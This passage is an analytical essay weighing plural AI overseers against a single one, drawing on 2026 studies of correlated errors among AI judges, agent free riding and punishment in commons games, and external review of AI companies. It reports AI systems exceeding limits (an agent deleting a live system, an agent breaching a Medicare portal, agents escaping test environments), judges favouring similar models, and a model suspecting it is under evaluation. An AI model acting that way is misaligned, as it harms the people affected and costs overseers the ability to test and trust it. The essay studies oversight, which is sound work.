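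*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Removing the 5.5% of questions whose official answers an audit had flagged as possibly wrong changed the result very little. The paper checked this because a wrong official answer would make every good model appear to make the same mistake.

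Some of the shared error may still come from questions that would mislead people too. That would not help the police, because a well-disguised laboratory could fool every watcher.

### What a second watcher adds

The formula for two watchers is simple. If they miss shares *p* and *q* of all attempts, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

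Two independent watchers that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.36, they would together miss 4.2%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that to 3.3%. Halving each watcher's miss rate would help more, reducing the joint rate to 2.0% even with a correlation of 0.36.

The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which 15 models from five families judged whether claims were true. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. When the models' verdicts were read in a different way, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Buying watchers from different makers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless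 each watcher is also good.

Newer and more capable models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers. Individually, the models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge. On a second set of questions, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

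One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the usual approximation is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on deciding whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between the models' judgments was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

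Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 judges. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six judges. That comparison slightly favors people, because other people defined the right answers.

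*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a different kind of AI would bring more variety. It tested systems built specifically to make judgements and found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of these systems made.

Pairing a strong model with a weaker one is more promising. In the work by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the strongest models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download, which were wrong about 34% of the time. If the same error rates applied to spotting illegal laboratories, two of the strong models would both miss about 4.8% of them, while a strong model and a small one would both miss about 3.6%. The small model would also wrongly flag about a third of innocent laboratories, so a flag from it could justify a second look at the evidence but would hardly justify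 a raid.

### One model often knows the answer

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that one of the voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A rule that lets any one watcher order an inspection would act on a lone correct answer that a majority rule would ignore.

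But the 98.4% is partly due to multiple choice, where one of 15 models may find the right answer by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that they almost never all failed together on multiple-choice tests. They all failed together more often when they had to write their own answers, sometimes to the same science questions. The joint failures were also 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the correlations between pairs of models implied. Policing is closer to the tests with written answers, because inspectors don't have a short list of what a laboratory might be making.

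AI judges are also lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the work of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for each model's actual accuracy. A large Alibaba model marked a smaller one from the same family as 71% correct and a more accurate one from Meta as 67%. If this carries over to policing, an AI inspector could go easy on a rogue AI of similar design without colluding with it. An attacker could also exploit the similarity. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a weakness to one type of attack can spread across models with similar architecture.

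Authorities that compare their records can't detect what they all missed, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution. They asked each model to judge a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the test works without anyone knowing which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test alone was enough to establish that at least 11% were.

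Inspectors could do the same by asking several AI watchers whether one laboratory had bought more growth medium than another, and later whether it had bought less. But this check finds only contradictions. A model that answers both questions wrongly would still pass, and a model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, even if it is often wrong.

All these tests use ordinary questions with known answers, which models get wrong often enough for researchers to count the failures. The results can't be used to estimate how often AI watchers would miss a pandemic plot. But they make independent errors a poor starting assumption, and treating the AI watchers in a plural order as separate witnesses would badly overstate the order's reliability.

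### Who cleans the river?

Watchers that can spot a crime may still leave the work to one another, as Diekmann's volunteers did. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in two games where each agent scored points only for the apples it ate. In one game, apples grew only while an agent kept a river clean. In the other, an eaten apple grew back only if other apples remained nearby. Five agents played five rounds in the same world and kept notes between rounds. They could watch each other but not talk or punish.

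The researchers first made each team from five copies of one model. With nearly all eight models tested, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the game went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 shared the cleaning most widely and earned the most, though their participation fell too. Every team stripped the orchard in every round. The orchard lasted longest with Claude, but from the third round on, almost all Claude agents concluded that the others would eat whatever they saved.

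So identical copies can free ride on each other, and a single overseer might not avoid this by running a million copies of one honest inspector. But the copies in these games had separate scores, and an overseer could presumably reward its copies for the whole team's result instead.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models into the same game. At the river, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team gathered more apples than any team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard, Claude soon stopped limiting how many apples it picked, and they ran out as fast as they did for the other models' teams.

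This fits Hirshleifer's distinction between kinds of joint effort. One willing agent can clean a river for everybody, but it can't save an orchard by restraining itself while four others overharvest. The evidence is thin, with only three sampled worlds for each game, and harvesting apples is very different from handling pathogens. But these models are among the newest tested in this way, and the best of them only delayed the collapse.

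### Paying to punish

People playing public goods games usually cooperate more when they can punish free riders, but AI agents may not. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Only one group allowed sanctions. Its members received another 20 tokens to keep or spend, and each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

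The table compares some of the models with people in the human experiment on which the researchers based the game.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
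| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The best model contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. It relied on rewards, which an authority can pay for each contribution. Rewards are a poor tool against rare crimes, because an authority can't pay eight billion people every day for not releasing a pathogen.

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, mostly cooperated less than the others. Their explanations often showed why. One o1-mini agent reasoned that it would earn the most by contributing nothing when nobody could enforce cooperation. These models are now old, and the strongest model in the apple games was also the most cooperative, so the results don't show that smarter AI is always more selfish.

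Punishment may not deter AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated, with AI agents, an experiment in which the threat of punishment had raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Punishment slightly lowered the AI agents' contributions. Agents punished more in one round also did not punish noticeably more in the next, so they showed almost no sign of revenge, which is one of the main faults of peer punishment among people. But if fines and threats don't change what an AI does, other AIs would have to stop it directly, and a system built on deterrence would need more force to police AIs than to police people.

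### When agents write the laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents design their own institutions. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and any agent that caught too little and used up its savings starved. In most versions of the experiment, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member. In one version, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models from four providers.

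| Fish stocks | Who makes the laws | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with no starvation |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Nobody | 52.5% |
| Plentiful | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| Too few for five | Nobody | 0% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too few for five | One agent | 15.0% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with longer reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with a starting reserve | 27.5% |

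Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the gain was not significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When there were too few fish, one ruler did somewhat better than a vote, but this difference could also be due to chance. Giving the voters more time to think or some savings to share raised survival more than giving one agent all the power did.

The votes usually failed because agents were unwilling to expel anyone. They often proposed expulsion, but proposals that named someone to expel passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then tested one law, changing only its timing. It passed 8% of the time when voters could immediately see who would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later.

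The low survival rate is weak evidence of how such a group would treat a criminal, because the neighbour the agents refused to expel was innocent. The effect of timing is more relevant. A council of authorities may find it easier to agree on a penalty before anyone has broken the rule than to impose one on a particular member. That is a reason to set the sanctions for sheltering a rogue AI well in advance, but also to set them with care, because the agents approved in the abstract an action they would not take against a particular victim, even when they had read the law's full code.

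### Outside review of AI companies

Several bodies already scrutinize AI companies, and none is in charge of the others. Their record is a small trial of plural authority, though not one that supporters of plural authority would have designed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) describes international AI governance as fragmented and mostly non-binding, with a few companies making many of the important decisions. It cites a 2024 United Nations count showing that only seven states had joined all seven of the main international initiatives, while 100 had joined none.

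The best result so far comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

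The two verdicts were the same, but the reasons for them matter more. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, whereas limited capability offers less protection as the company makes its models more capable. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to expect the conclusion to stop holding. METR had also seen examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A second reviewer with its own access was therefore modestly useful. However, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so both reviewers may miss the same problems.

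METR also found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI later extended that monitoring, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

Both cases depended on companies that gave an outsider access. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what monitors could learn without that access. They interviewed 14 specialists in intelligence, security and AI, and concluded that public sources could reveal some warning signs but could not detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence. The most useful evidence is in the private records of AI companies and of the few cloud providers that run their models.

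Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international monitoring body, independent of the AI developers and of any single state. They think steady funding from outside the industry would help it more than any other structural change. The case of the auditors in Gujarat, who reported false figures while the factories paid them, supports that advice. The proposal also covers AI systems already in use, which can have problems that tests before release missed. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business responded to a routine repair job by deleting and rebuilding the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

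### Late warnings and limited reach

Even with several watchers, the one with every reason to act may not learn of a harm in time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In the three months before the government found out, a pathogen would have spread around the world.

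Scrutiny of the leading companies also does little about people who use other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to stronger ones. A model that anyone can download gives offenders a safe haven they can reach without travelling. However, the centre said that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, so in this case defenders didn't need to police every model.

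Even a large authority may not know how far its powers go. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI law exempts research and that the Commission therefore has no power over such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law does not cover an AI that escapes during testing, before it is a finished product.

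None of this shows that a single overseer would have done better. It would have needed the same private records and the legal right to see them. But it would not have had to wait for a company to decide which government to tell. A system of many authorities could gain the same advantage by requiring anyone who discovers a breach to report it at once to every affected authority.

### Testing an overseer that suspects a test

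Testing an AI overseer on a million imaginary cases, as its defenders might suggest, works only if it behaves the same way in tests as in real life, and AI systems increasingly notice when they may be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

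A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have anyway, but auditors can't tell whether it did. Suppose an AI passes 1,000 tests without a fault. If every test counts, auditors can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If only the 40 tests in which it suspected nothing count, they can be equally confident only that it fails less than about 7% of the time. At that rate, they would need about 75,000 tests to collect the 3,000 clean results that would support a 99.9% success rate.

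An overseer that always suspected a test might always behave well, just as guards shirk less when they expect a mock attack. This would be reassuring for everyday decisions, but it would not help with the most important one, which is whether to seize control when it really could. Auditors can describe an army to an AI, but they can't put it in command of one as an experiment. Once it does command an army, it can check that the situation is real.

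Auditors might do better by looking inside the system. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' answers with simple readings of their internal activity. Two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by the internal readings. The readings were more accurate, but the errors of different models were just as correlated as they were in the answers. The test also used plain factual claims, and a reading that detects a false statement about numbers may not detect a plan that the system has reason to hide.

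Realistic tests are probably easier to arrange when there are many authorities. One authority could send another's AI a fake order for dangerous DNA through the normal channels, and the AI could check the story only against its own records. A single overseer would be harder to fool the more it monitored, because with access to every laboratory, supplier and police file it could look up whether the customer existed.
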